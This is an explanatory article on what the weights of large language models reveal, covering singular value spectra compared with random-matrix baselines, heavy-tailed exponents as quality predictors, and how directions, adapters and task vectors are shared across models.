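# What the weights of a large language model reveal about its training and its workings

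## What are a language model's weights, and what would it mean to read them?

A large language model is a program that takes text and computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. Its weights, or parameters, are the numbers that determine how it computes those probabilities from the text. They start out random. Training adjusts them a little at a time until the predictions fit a very large body of text, and afterwards they stay the same for every input. A small model such as Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B has about 1.5 billion of them, and the largest models have hundreds of times as many.

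A model's weights and its architecture, the fixed recipe for which numbers to multiply and add in what order, together determine what the model will do on every possible input, as *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability* (Atkinson, 2024) points out. The weights must therefore contain whatever the model learned, but it is much less clear that anyone can extract it by looking at the numbers. The usual view is that the weights are a black box. *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models* (He and Cao, 2026) disputes this, and judging its claim requires defining some terms.

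*Weight space*, or parameter space, is the space where each point is one complete setting of a network's weights. A model with 1.5 billion weights is a single point in a space of 1.5 billion dimensions, and training moves that point. Many points represent the same function. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard example of swapping two neurons inside a layer, along with all the weights attached to them, which leaves every output unchanged.

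### The matrices in a transformer

Most of today's large language models are transformers, and their weights are arranged in a few types of matrix. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes these types in the order the model uses them.

The embedding matrix has one row for each token in the vocabulary. Each row is a vector, a list of hundreds to tens of thousands of numbers, depending on the size of the model. A token's vector is the starting value of the *residual stream*, a running total at each position in the text that every later layer adds to. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix converts the total at the last position into one score for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

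In between comes a stack of blocks (96 of them in GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020), each with an attention part and a feed-forward part. Attention moves information from earlier positions to the current one. It consists of several heads that run in parallel, and each head has four matrices. The query matrix W_Q turns the vector at the current position into a query. The key matrix W_K turns the vector at each position up to and including the current one into a key. The better a key matches the query, the larger the share of attention that position gets. The value matrix W_V then extracts what to carry over from each position, and the output matrix W_O puts it into the form that the head adds to the residual stream. With x_i for the vector at position i, and leaving aside how the model keeps track of word order:

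```
share(i, j) = softmax over j of  (W_Q x_i) · (W_K x_j) / √d_h
output(i)   = sum over j ≤ i of  share(i, j) · W_O W_V x_j
```

Here d_h is the number of dimensions inside the head. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues observe in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) that the four matrices act in two pairs. The product of W_Q and W_K determines where the head takes information from, and the product of W_O and W_V determines what information it moves.

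The feed-forward part works on each position separately. A first matrix, W_in, compares the residual stream with many stored patterns, one per neuron. A non-linear function mostly suppresses the weak matches, and a second matrix, W_out, adds a vector to the stream for each neuron in proportion to how strongly it matched. Qwen, Llama and many other recent models use three matrices instead, called gate, up and down. The gate and up matrices both process the input. The model applies a non-linear function to the gate result and multiplies it by the up result, and the down matrix brings the product back to the width of the stream. Attention and feed-forward matrices hold most of a model's weights, and He and Cao analyse these matrices.

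### Weights and activations

An *activation* is a number that the network computes while processing a particular input, such as an entry of the residual stream or the strength of a neuron's match. Activations change from token to token, while the weights stay the same for every input.

Most interpretability research, the attempt to work out what happens inside trained networks, studies activations. The main reason is practical. An experimenter can feed in a hundred sentences about Paris and a hundred about something else, and see which activations change. Weights come with no such handle. The most popular method at the start of 2025, sparse dictionary learning, splits activations into a large set of directions of which only a few are active at a time. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, list its troubles: it leaves sizeable reconstruction errors,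 it does not seem to find one canonical set of units, and it is unclear how to get from its directions to the mechanisms that use them. (Their own proposal is to divide the weights themselves into parts.)

An activation study also depends on which inputs are chosen. Atkinson agrees that discarding activations would be foolish, but worries about behaviour that appears only under a rare combination of conditions. The weights already contain the response to those conditions, but an activation study finds it only if someone happens to try them. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) describes work from weights alone as "closer to reading a program than to observing a computation".

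The two kinds of evidence can agree. *Circuit Insights* (2025) took a direction inside a language model that is active on variants of the word "all", traced what fed into it on the prompt "The team completed all", and compared the result with the strongest connections in the weights. Some links appeared in both, and the trace also contained links that depended on the other words in the prompt. This is a single case study, but it fits the guess that weights show which connections exist in general and activations show which of them a given sentence uses.

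### Singular values and directions

The crudest way to read a matrix would be one number at a time. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tried something close to this. For a given weight, they had a language model briefly describe the inputs on which removing that weight changes the studied model's predictions, then checked the description against new text. In sparse transformers, where most weights are zero, between 12% and 31% of the weights had a description that passed this check. The share was lower in ordinary dense models.

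Dense models are also hard to read because the axes of the residual stream are arbitrary. Elhage and colleagues note that one could rotate the stream, and all the matrices that interact with it, without changing the model's behaviour. The rotation would change the entries of those matrices, so a description that depends on single entries partly reflects an arbitrary choice of axes. The singular value decomposition (SVD) is less affected, because a rotation doesn't change the singular values.

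The SVD factors any matrix W into UΣVᵀ. Multiplying an input by W means measuring how much of the input lies along each of a set of perpendicular input directions (the columns of V), multiplying each amount by a gain (the diagonal entries of Σ), and sending the result out along a matching output direction (the columns of U). The gains are the *singular values*, the directions are the *singular vectors*, and the full list of gains is the *spectrum*. *Mathematics of Data Science* (Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer, 2026) gives the full treatment.

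A two-by-two matrix is small enough to do by hand:

```
W = |  2  −1 |        WᵀW = |  5  −4 |
    |  1  −2 |              | −4   5 |
```

The input directions are the eigenvectors of WᵀW, the vectors that WᵀW stretches without turning, and the stretch factors are the squares of the singular values. Multiplying WᵀW by (1, −1) gives (9, −9), a stretch of 9. Multiplying it by (1, 1) gives (1, 1) back, a stretch of 1. So the singular values are 3 and 1. Applying W itself to the two input directions gives the output directions:

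```
W (1, −1) = (3, 3)  = 3 · (1, 1)
W (1,  1) = (1, −1) = 1 · (1, −1)
```

Strictly, each direction should be divided by √2 to have length one. The matrix responds mainly to the difference between its two inputs and passes that difference on to both outputs equally, which is not obvious from its four entries. The input (3, 1) is one part (1, −1) plus two parts (1, 1), so the output should be 3 · (1, 1) + 2 · (1, −1) = (5, 1), and ordinary multiplication gives the same result. Many papers, including He and Cao's, write the input to the left of the matrix, which swaps the roles of U and V.

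The *rank* of a matrix is the number of its nonzero singular values, which is 2 here. Keeping only the largest singular value and its two directions leaves a rank-one matrix with 1.5 and −1.5 in each row. Bandeira and colleagues prove that no other rank-one matrix is closer to the original. The same holds for matrices of any size, so a few large singular values and their directions can approximate a huge matrix when the rest are small.

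Trained matrices seldom have singular values of exactly zero, so their plain rank is not very informative. *Stable rank* is more useful because it "downweights negligible singular values" (*Beyond Perplexity*, 2026). *MSign* (Ren, Ding and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the sum of the squared singular values divided by the square of the largest. For the matrix above, it is (9 + 1)/9, or about 1.1. A matrix with one singular value of 10 and 999 of 0.1 has rank 1,000 but a stable rank of also about 1.1.

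A *subspace* is the set of all combinations of some chosen directions. For instance, the ten input directions with the largest gains span the ten-dimensional subspace of inputs that the matrix amplifies most. To find out whether two matrices amplify the same inputs most, researchers measure the angles between these subspaces. The first angle is the smallest between any vector in one subspace and any vector in the other. Each later angle is the smallest between vectors perpendicular to those already chosen, so two ten-dimensional subspaces have ten angles. The subspaces coincide if all the angles are zero and are perpendicular if all are 90 degrees. Comparing subspaces is more reliable than comparing single singular vectors, because when two gains are nearly equal, a tiny change to the matrix can rotate their vectors a long way within the plane they span while hardly moving the plane.

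### Before and after post-training

Developers usually train a model in two stages. Pre-training on general text produces the *base model*. *Post-training* covers everything after that: instruction tuning on examples of requests with good answers, distillation (imitating a stronger model's outputs), and reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. He and Cao mainly compare three published models with the same architecture. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B is the base model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct is its instruction-tuned version, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B was trained on long chains of reasoning written by a larger model.

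Because the matrices of such models line up entry for entry, one can subtract them. The *weight difference* ΔW is the weights after some further training minus the weights before. Tang, Yu and colleagues note in *On the Editability of Delta Parameters in Post-Trained Models* that these differences fully reflect the effects of post-training. This must be true, because nothing else in the network has changed. ΔW has its own SVD, and the directions in which training changed a matrix most need not be those in which the matrix acts most strongly. Suppose post-training moved the top right entry of the example matrix from −1 to −0.9. Then ΔW has a single non-zero entry, 0.1, with input direction (0, 1) and output direction (1, 0), neither of which is a singular vector of W.

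### Two senses of "black box"

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) distinguishes two meanings of "black box": a model may be proprietary, so that outsiders cannot inspect it, or it may be too complicated for any human to comprehend. A commercial language model that runs only on its owner's servers is usually a black box in both senses, because outsiders cannot see its weights and even the owner cannot explain them.

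Anyone can download an open-weight model such as Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and look at every number in it. Such a model can be a black box only in the sense that nobody can say what the numbers mean.

### Regularity, diagnosis, mechanism

"Nobody can say what the numbers mean" is itself too coarse, because there are grades of success.

The lowest is a *regularity*, a repeatable pattern in the numerical values of the weights. Elhage and colleagues looked at the embedding and unembedding vectors of their larger models and found that the spectrum fell off quickly, with the vectors concentrated in a fairly small fraction of the available dimensions. Even establishing a regularity requires a *null model*, an uninformative comparison such as a random matrix of the same shape, to show that the pattern would not have appeared anyway.

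A *diagnosis* is a true statement about the model, inferred from its weights. Atkinson trained 60,000 small image classifiers, each to pick out one of 1,000 kinds of object, and then trained a separate network to predict from a classifier's weights which kind of object it picks out. The network's top prediction was right for 71.3% of the classifiers that were not in its training data, compared with 0.1% by chance.

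A *mechanism* is an account of how the weights compute the output. Elhage and colleagues start with the clearest example, a transformer with no layers. It looks up the current token's embedding and passes it directly to the unembedding. Multiplying these two matrices gives a table that describes the whole model, with one entry for every pair of tokens. Each entry is the score the model gives the second token when it has just seen the first. The entry for "Barack" followed by "Obama" would be high. With one attention layer and no feed-forward layers, they could still convert the raw weights into readable tables, now covering triples of tokens. They had much less success with feed-forward layers, and wrote that they remained a very long way from fully reverse engineering large models.

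A pattern in the weights can be used for diagnosis only if something ties it to a fact about the model. If embeddings are concentrated in every larger model, the concentration cannot distinguish one such model from another. Ren and colleagues found a more informative pattern in a transformer of 5 million parameters, where the stable rank of the early layers dropped sharply around step 20,000, just before training broke down. To link the drop to the breakdown, they proved that low stable rank, combined with a growing alignment between neighbouring layers, makes the training updates explode. They also showed that resetting the singular values every hundred steps or so prevented the breakdown in four models of up to 3 billion parameters. This work explains why a training run fails, but leaves open how the trained weights turn a sentence into a prediction.

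It is possible to identify what a model learned to recognise without knowing how it does so. Atkinson checked what his guessing network relied on by scrambling the neurons of the classifiers without moving the attached weights to match. This should wreck a classifier's behaviour but leave the overall statistics of its weights much the same. With one layer scrambled, the guesses got worse but stayed far better than chance, and they got worse still as he scrambled more layers. So the network was relying at least partly on statistical traces that training for a given object leaves in the weights, which remain even after scrambling disrupts the classifier's computation.

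### The claim under test

He and Cao report that post-training multiplies the singular values of each matrix by nearly the same factor and rotates its input and output directions in step. They call this a fundamental law of how weights change. They write that their results challenge the view of a large model's parameter space as a black box, and that they have uncovered "the first clear regularities in how parameters evolve during training".

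If those two patterns hold up, "regularities" is the right word for them, but regularities are a weak reason to stop calling something a black box. The paper also argues that the rotations encode the meaning a model acquires in post-training, and that the scaling works like a temperature setting, making the model's predictions more or less sharply peaked. These are claims about mechanism, and they need a different kind of evidence. *Weight Oracles* (2026) also treats weights as structured stores of learned behaviour, but is more cautious. It notes that the supporting findings come from populations of small models, and treats it as an open hypothesis that the structure is as recoverable in large language models.

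## What regular patterns do the spectra of trained weight matrices show?

A new model's weights are random numbers, so the null model for a spectrum is the spectrum of a random matrix. This is very predictable. Take a matrix with N rows and M columns, where N is at least M, and draw every entry independently with mean zero and variance σ². If the matrix is large, its singular values fill a range with sharp edges, and the edges depend only on σ and the shape. This is the Marchenko–Pastur law, and Martin and Mahoney (2018), in *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks*, used it as a baseline for trained networks. Writing λ for a squared singular value divided by N, and Q for N/M:

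```
lower edge:  λ₋ = σ² (1 − 1/√Q)²
upper edge:  λ₊ = σ² (1 + 1/√Q)²
density(λ) = Q / (2πσ²λ) · √((λ₊ − λ)(λ − λ₋))   between the edges, 0 outside
```

The key matrices of Meta's Llama-3-8B have a 4:1 shape, 4,096 by 1,024. For a random matrix of this shape, with σ = 1 and Q = 4, the edges are (1 − ½)² = 0.25 and (1 + ½)² = 2.25. Their square roots are 0.5 and 1.5, so all the singular values (divided by √N) lie in that range. The range is narrow because 1,024 random columns of 4,096 numbers all have nearly the same length and are nearly perpendicular. If they were exactly perpendicular and equally long, every singular value would be 1, but small overlaps between the columns spread the values out. A square matrix has more columns for the same number of rows, so the overlaps have a larger effect and the range widens to 0–2.

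The edges stay sharp at realistic sizes. Martin and Mahoney estimate that chance shifts the largest λ by about 0.02 or less in matrices with at least 400 or so columns, so a singular value of 1.7 in the 4:1 example would be clear evidence of something non-random.

A stable rank far below the plain rank is not evidence of learning, because random matrices show the same gap. In the example, the average λ is 1 and the largest is 2.25, so a random matrix of this shape has a stable rank of about 1,024/2.25, or 455, compared with a plain rank of 1,024.

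### Outliers

*Small Singular Values Matter* (Staats, Thamm and Rosenow, 2024) compared the trained language models BERT, Pythia-410M and Llama-3.1-8B with this law. In all three, the query matrices had singular values well above the law's upper edge, while the attention-output matrices were much closer to the random prediction. Key and value matrices also had large outliers in the Pythia and Llama blocks that the paper examined.

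To test whether the outliers matter to how the models process text, they ran text through the models and found the directions in which each layer's activations vary most. A matrix's input directions overlapped little with these inside the Marchenko–Pastur range and much more outside it. In one BERT matrix the overlap was above 0.5, where 1 would mean identical directions and the space has 768 dimensions. Zeroing the largest tenth of the singular values also damaged Pythia's predictions for every type of matrix, though some of the smallest singular values matter too. The spectrum shows which matrices training changed a lot and along which directions, but not what the model uses those directions for.

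Dewage, Pensky and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention*, counted outliers in 11 transformers and got a different result, with nearly as many in attention-output matrices as in query matrices. This is probably because of how they set the threshold. They estimate the noise variance by dividing the median squared singular value by 1 + Q, which they acknowledge is approximate. For a random square matrix, this gives only about a third of the true variance, so applying the standard edge formula would count nearly a third of the singular values as outliers. The last column below gives the number of outliers that the Marchenko–Pastur law predicts at this threshold for random matrices of the same shapes.

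| Matrix in Llama-3-8B | Singular values | Average outliers per layer | Expected if random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 4,096 | 1,535 (37%) | about 1,290 (31%) |
| Attention output | 4,096 | 1,490 (36%) | about 1,290 (31%) |
| Key | 1,024 | 341 (33%) | about 140 (13%) |
| Value | 1,024 | 219 (21%) | about 140 (13%) |

Dewage and colleagues conclude that query matrices have the most structure and value matrices the least, but key matrices differ most from the null model. One of their experiments fits the null-model comparison better than their conclusion. Deleting 234,000 unusually large entries from Llama-3-8B's key matrices lowered its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, by 21.8 points, while deleting 883,000 from the query matrices lowered it by 17.2.

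They also zeroed every outlier in Mistral-7B, which lowered its score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely ending to a passage, from 81% to 26%, about chance. Because this removed the largest third of the singular values in its attention matrices, the drop is good evidence that large singular values matter but only weak evidence that the threshold separates what the model learned from noise. Removing singular values below the threshold from two other models lowered their MMLU scores by 6 to 13 points, so the part that looks random isn't just noise.

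### Heavy tails and WeightWatcher

A random bulk plus a few outliers describes the spectra of small, old networks fairly well. In larger networks such as AlexNet and Inception, both image classifiers, Martin and Mahoney found no clear edge. The density of λ declined gradually over a wide range, which is what "heavy-tailed" means here. Their explanation, which they called *heavy-tailed self-regularization*, is that training builds correlations at many scales into the weights even without an explicit penalty on complexity. They sorted spectra into five phases, from random-like through bulk-plus-spikes to heavy-tailed, and added a pathological sixth in which a few huge values dominate and the matrix loses most of its rank.

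In *SETOL*, Martin and Hinrichs (2025) note that individual weights almost always fit a Laplace distribution, whose tails fall off exponentially and so are not heavy. The spectrum's heavy tail must therefore come from how the weights are arranged in the matrix, and shuffling them would destroy it.

Martin's open-source tool WeightWatcher summarises each tail by the exponent α of a power law, in which the density of eigenvalues λ is proportional to λ^(−α). A smaller α means a heavier tail. Doubling λ halves the number of eigenvalues above it when α is 2, and cuts that number to an eighth when α is 4.

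To fit α, the tool has to decide where the tail starts. For a candidate starting point λ_min with n eigenvalues above it, the maximum-likelihood estimate for a pure power law is:

```
α = 1 + n / (sum of ln(λᵢ / λ_min))
```

Four eigenvalues of 1, 2, 4 and 8, with λ_min = 1, would give an exponent of α = 1 + 4/4.16 ≈ 1.96. The tool then measures the largest gap between the fitted and actual cumulative distributions, repeats the fit with other values of λ_min, and keeps the fit with the smallest gap. Martin and Hinrichs admit that two quite different values of λ_min can fit almost equally well. They also suggest that a study that found no power laws in network weights probably failed to choose λ_min and α together.

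According to the theory, well-trained layers typically have α between 2 and 6, and 80–90% of layers in large modern networks fall in that range. The ideal value is 2. A layer with α below 2 may be overfitted, and one with α above 6 is close to random, which suggests too little training or too many parameters for the data.

### How well does the exponent predict quality?

Martin, Peng and Mahoney (2020) ran the largest test, in *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks*. They computed several statistics from the weights alone for hundreds of published models and compared them with the reported test accuracies. The main statistic was a weighted α, which multiplies each layer's exponent by the logarithm of that layer's largest eigenvalue and averages over layers. In a series of 19 ResNet image classifiers, it explained 89% of the variance in test error, against 74%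 for the largest eigenvalue alone. In a smaller series, VGG, the largest eigenvalue did better (98% against 92%).

The summary across architectures covers 108 vision models, but it includes only series with at least five models and a positive correlation with test error. This selection makes the averages look better than they would for a series chosen at random.

OpenAI's original GPT and GPT-2 small have the same architecture, but GPT-2 small learned from more and better data. Some of GPT's layers had an α as high as 12, while all of GPT-2 small's were at most 6. Here α does support the diagnosis that GPT is less well trained. The weighted version of α ranks the two models the wrong way round (7.0 for GPT and 9.6 for GPT-2 small, where lower should be better), because some of GPT's layers have abnormally small eigenvalues. The plain average doesn't track improvement with size either. It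 was 3.82 for GPT-2 medium, 3.97 for large and 3.81 for XL.

Differences in depth can reverse the relationship between α and accuracy. Martin and Mahoney (2021), in *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest*, studied about 150 image classifiers from a public competition. Among models of the same depth, which differed in settings such as batch size and weight decay, those with a lower α tended to be more accurate. But in one of the two tasks, when models of different depths were pooled, those with a higher α tended to be more accurate. Comparing two unrelated models by their average α could therefore give the wrong answer even if the theory holds within each family.

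α also failed more recently as a guide to quality, in a comparison of two versions of the same language model. *When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?* (2026) replaces layer normalisation, a step that rescales activations, with a simpler function called DyT. In the largest of the paper's five model sizes, trained on 118 million tokens, 92.2% of the DyT version's layers had an α below 6, compared with 63.6% for the ordinary version. This would usually suggest that the DyT version is healthier, but its loss on held-out text was 27.9% higher.

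There is also disagreement about what a low value means. Martin and Hinrichs treat α below 2 as a warning of overfitting, whereas *Distributed Specialization* (2025), which studies neurons that handle rare words, treats it as a sign of functional specialisation. (The two use different estimators, so their numbers may not be strictly comparable.)

Finally, the tails may not be power laws. Hodgkinson, Wang and Mahoney (2025), in *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality*, point out that log-normal distributions and power laws with an exponential cutoff can be impossible to tell apart from pure power laws in practice, and that the cutoff version sometimes fits weight spectra better. *Early-stopping for Transformer model training* (2025) tested query, key and value matrices against the exponential distribution, which is a weak test for a heavy tail, and lists the matrices that pass.

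There is good evidence that trained weight matrices regularly have heavy-tailed spectra, whatever the tails' exact form. α seems useful for comparing models with the same architecture or finding an unusual layer within one model. It is unreliable as a universal quality score, and it does not explain how any layer works.

### Why training produces such spectra

The simplest model that produces outliers is a deep linear network, which multiplies its input by several matrices in a row with no non-linear function in between. Saxe and colleagues solved its training exactly. Suppose there are two layers, and the correct overall matrix has its own singular values and directions, or *modes*. If the starting weights are small and line up with the modes, each mode learns independently. With s for a mode's correct strength and u for its current strength:

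```
du/dt = 2u (s − u)
time to reach half strength ≈ ln(s / u₀) / (2s),   where u₀ is the strength at the start
```

Growth is slow while u is small, then fast, then slow again as u approaches s. For example, if two modes with s = 3 and s = 1 both start at 0.001, the strong mode reaches half its final value at time 1.33, when the weak one is still at 1.4% of its own. The weak mode reaches half its final value only at time 3.45. Strong modes therefore emerge from the noise first, and partway through training the spectrum has a few outliers above a bulk that has hardly changed.

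Weight decay shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. On its own, it would scale all of a matrix's singular values equally and leave α and the stable rank unchanged, but training counteracts this shrinkage more strongly along strong modes. By the same equations, decay of strength c makes each mode of the two-layer network settle at s − c, or at zero if s is below c. With c = 0.5, modes of 3 and 1 end up at 2.5 and 0.5, so their ratio rises from 3 to 5. Query and key matrices also act through their product, so weight decay plausibly has a similar effect in attention.

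Evidence from real networks is consistent with this, but limited. In their 2018 experiments, Martin and Mahoney pushed a small image classifier into the rank-collapse phase with an extreme penalty on the size of its weights. Staats and colleagues attribute most of the change in Pythia's attention-output spectrum to regularisation. *AlphaDecay* (2025) proposes using the connection to balance the heavy tails of a language model's modules, by setting a separate weight decay for each one.

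The choice of optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, should matter too. Plain gradient descent favours strong modes because their gradients are larger. The optimizer Muon makes all the singular values of an update roughly equal. In the two-layer example, an idealised version of Muon would make both modes grow at the same speed, so the weak one, which has less far to grow, would finish first. A transformer is much more complicated, but the example shows that the data alone doesn't determine the order in which outliers appear.

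Optimizers may also affect which axes stand out. Dewage and colleagues found that one dimension of Llama-2-7B's residual stream, number 1,512, had unusually large weights in the attention-output matrix of all 32 layers. This would be an unlikely coincidence if the axes were arbitrary, as the architecture allows them to be. A commonly suspected cause is Adam, the standard optimizer for language models, which adjusts the step size for each weight separately, so its updates depend on the choice of axes.

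Batch size, the number of examples per update, has a large and well-documented effect on the spectra in small networks. When Martin and Mahoney reduced it from 500 to 2 in the same image classifier, the spectra changed from random-like to heavy-tailed, and test accuracy improved.

None of this explains why large networks have heavy tails. Hodgkinson and colleagues consider the usual explanations and find each one insufficient. Independent heavy-tailed entries would produce a heavy-tailed spectrum, but real weights don't have heavy-tailed entries. Random multiplicative noise in the updates fails as an explanation for the same reason. Correlations in the data surely contribute, since large datasets often have power-law spectra, but different architectures trained on the same data have different exponents, so these correlations can't be the only cause.

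Their own model combines three causes: correlations in the data, a lower "temperature" (less randomness left in training), and eigenvectors whose directions are more constrained. When eigenvectors are constrained in this way, eigenvalues repel one another less and spread into a tail. For weight matrices, the model predicts a power law with an exponential cutoff. It describes the kind of random matrix that training tends to produce and does not track the weights step by step.

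Martin and Hinrichs try to explain why α = 2 should be ideal. They treat a layer as a student imitating an unknown teacher, and use methods from statistical physics to estimate how well the student will do on new data. Their theory adds a second condition for an ideal layer, that the eigenvalues in the tail, suitably normalised, should multiply to 1. They tested the theory in detail on a three-layer network, where the two conditions agreed well, and report that they also agree in large pretrained models. These theories concern how training shapes a spectrum, so they are not mechanisms in the sense used here.

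### Spectra during pre-training

EleutherAI published checkpoints of Pythia from throughout training, which makes it useful for studying how spectra develop. Staats and colleagues found no overlap between weight and activation directions at the start, as expected. By step 1,000 of 143,000, in a block near the middle of the network, the directions with the largest singular values had begun to line up with the activations in every type of matrix they followed. The overlap then kept growing for the query, key and value matrices but shrank for the attention-output matrix. In the feed-forward matrices, the directions with the smallest singular values lined up with the activations only late in training. The deeper block 20 developed many more large singular values than block 2.

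Strong directions appear early in training and weak ones appear late, roughly as the linear network predicts. The attention-output matrix is an exception because it learns a direction and then loses it, which a linear network with a fixed target would not do.

Stable rank usually falls as outliers grow. In one layer of a small image classifier, Martin and Mahoney saw the largest eigenvalue rise from about 3.2 to 7.2 while the sum of the eigenvalues barely changed, so the stable rank roughly halved. A moderate decline like this is a normal part of learning, unlike the sudden drop that Ren and colleagues observed just before training broke down.

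The data a model trains on first can also have a lasting effect on its geometry. In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) trained 254-million-parameter models on about 100 billion tokens of text, after first training some of them briefly on formal logic proofs. The activations of the logic-trained model stayed concentrated in fewer directions throughout than those of the text-only model. The logic-trained model could also lose about 33% of its weights and still match the accuracy of the intact text-only model.

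### The unembedding matrix

The unembedding matrix is easier to interpret than the others because each row belongs to a known token. The score of a token is the dot product of its row w with the final hidden state h (the last value of the residual stream, after normalisation), so between two checkpoints:

```
change in score = Δh · w  +  h · Δw  +  Δh · Δw
```

A model can thus start giving a correct answer because its hidden state improved, the row improved, or both did. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) separated these effects in Pythia and in OLMo-2-7B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI.

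One study described every row of a weight matrix at 32 checkpoints with a shared set of directions, using only a few for each row. Each direction could change over time but kept its identity, which made it possible to follow groups of tokens moving together. In all three Pythia sizes, the matrix reorganised most between steps 512 and about 1,600, or 0.4% to 1.1% of the way through training. OLMo-2 had a similar peak at 1–3%, but it did not stand out clearly from a null model that shifted the measurements randomly in time.

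Around the same period, the rows began to reflect meaning. He and colleagues trained simple classifiers to tell from a token's row whether it belonged to each of 35 broad categories in the lexical database WordNet, such as animals. In Pythia-160M, median accuracy on held-out tokens rose from 50% (chance) to 87% by the end of training, and all 35 categories were detectable by step 1,000. Word frequency and length did not explain the result. This test needs only the weights and the category labels, and it reveals more specific information than a spectrum can. It shows that the model has learned to group animal words together, but not how it uses the grouping.

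The hidden states developed earlier than the rows. At training step 512, a classifier could tell from Pythia-6.9B's hidden state whether the subject of a sentence was singular or plural, with almost perfect accuracy, but the model was still at chance when choosing between verb forms such as "is" and "are".

He and colleagues then trained models of 31 million parameters that differed only in the learning rate of the unembedding matrix. Each fourfold increase in that rate halved the step at which the typical direction peaked, from 128 to 64 to 32. Early in training, the version with the highest rate had a loss 1.20 nats lower than the standard one (a nat is a unit of prediction error), but by the end all versions were within 0.06 nats. An early checkpoint can therefore look more advanced simply because one matrix had a higher learning rate.

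## Do different models share the same directions in weight space?

Two matrices can have identical spectra and completely different singular vectors, so the regular spectra of trained models don't show whether the models also share directions. If they do, a direction found in one model might mean the same thing in another, and researchers wouldn't have to analyze each new set of weights from scratch.

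### Intrinsic dimension

Training has far more degrees of freedom than it needs. To measure how many it needs, *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (Li, Farkhoor and colleagues, 2018) starts with a toy problem: find 1,000 numbers such that the first hundred sum to 1, the second hundred to 2, and so on. There are only ten constraints, so the solutions fill 990 of the 1,000 dimensions, and the problem's *intrinsic dimension* is the remaining 10.

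Nobody can count the constraints on a real network this way, so Li and colleagues train it inside a random slice of weight space:

```
θ = θ₀ + P z
```

Here θ₀ is the list of all D starting weights, P is a fixed random matrix with D rows and d columns, and z is a list of d numbers, all zero at first. Training changes only z. The intrinsic dimension is the smallest d at which the network reaches 90% of the accuracy of an ordinarily trained one. A classifier of handwritten digits with 199,210 weights had an intrinsic dimension of about 750. Across 20 networks for the same task, the largest with 24 times as many weights as the smallest, the intrinsic dimension varied only by a factor of 1.33. *Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks* (2026) reports that, for networks that solve differential equations, training in 10 dimensions was enough to match ordinary training,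 though it took longer.

Because P is random, the results imply that solutions extend in nearly all the dimensions of weight space, rather than sitting in some special small subspace. Otherwise, a small random slice would almost never contain a solution. Similarly, in three-dimensional space, a random line almost always hits a given plane but almost never hits a given line. A different random P would lead to a different solution, and the two solutions would have hardly any direction in common.

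*Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta, 2020) applied the method to language models, with the pre-trained weights as θ₀. Training only 200 numbers was enough for RoBERTa, which has over 100 million weights, to reach 90% of its fully fine-tuned performance on MRPC, a test of whether two sentences are paraphrases. Larger models tended to have lower intrinsic dimensions after the same number of pre-training updates. These results suggest that pre-training already supplies most of what the task requires, so fine-tuning has little to add.

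Low-rank adapters (LoRA) also take advantage of this low intrinsic dimension, as *Rethinking Parameter Sharing for LLM Fine-Tuning with Multiple LoRAs* (Ban and Ji, 2025) explains. An adapter writes each weight difference as a product ΔW = BA, where A has only r rows and B has r columns. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and r = 16, training sets 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million. A low intrinsic dimension makes it plausible that so few numbers are enough, but it doesn't imply that low rank is the right restriction.

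Usually A starts out random and B starts at zero. Ban and Ji found that A then hardly changes, and most of the learning happens in B. In effect, the adapter projects its input onto r nearly random directions, much like the random P above.

The A matrices of adapters for different tasks can look alike because they started from the same random seed, rather than because the tasks share knowledge, as earlier researchers had thought. Ban and Ji fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on classification and on summarisation, with the same or different seeds for A. The A matrices were highly similar when the seed was the same, even across tasks, and had little in common when the seeds differed, even for the same task. The B matrices were relatively more similar across both tasks and seeds, so they are the better place to look for shared knowledge.

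Two adapters can also learn much the same thing without sharing directions. *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* (2026) compares adapters that differ only in their random seeds, in a model that predicts brain scans. The weight changes from two seeds were almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of 0.026, but their effects on the predictions had a correlation of 0.93. So the similarity of two adapters' directions is not a reliable measure of whether they have learned the same thing.

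### Task vectors and straight lines

The weight differences of all of a model's matrices, taken together, form a *task vector*. One can add it to the base model, subtract it, or combine it with the task vectors of other fine-tunes:

```
θ_new = θ_base + a·τ₁ + b·τ₂
```

Ideally, the new model will have both skills, or will lose a skill if that skill's vector has a negative coefficient. This could easily fail, because a network's output is a very non-linear function of its weights. But fine-tuning usually moves the weights only a short way, and over short distances a smooth function is nearly linear. If that holds here, the effects of the two vectors add up.

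A related test mixes the weights of two trained models in proportions that run from all A to all B, and measures the loss at each step. If the loss stays low throughout, the models have *linear mode connectivity*. Networks with different random starting weights usually fail this test, partly because their neurons are in a different order. For example, a network with two hidden neurons can compute relu(x) − relu(−x), which equals x (relu keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero). Swapping the two neurons doesn't change the output, but averaging the original weights with the swapped ones makes them all zero, so the halfway model outputs zero for every input. Han and colleagues describe Git Re-Basin, a method that reorders one network's neurons to match the other's, after which independently trained networks can sometimes be averaged.

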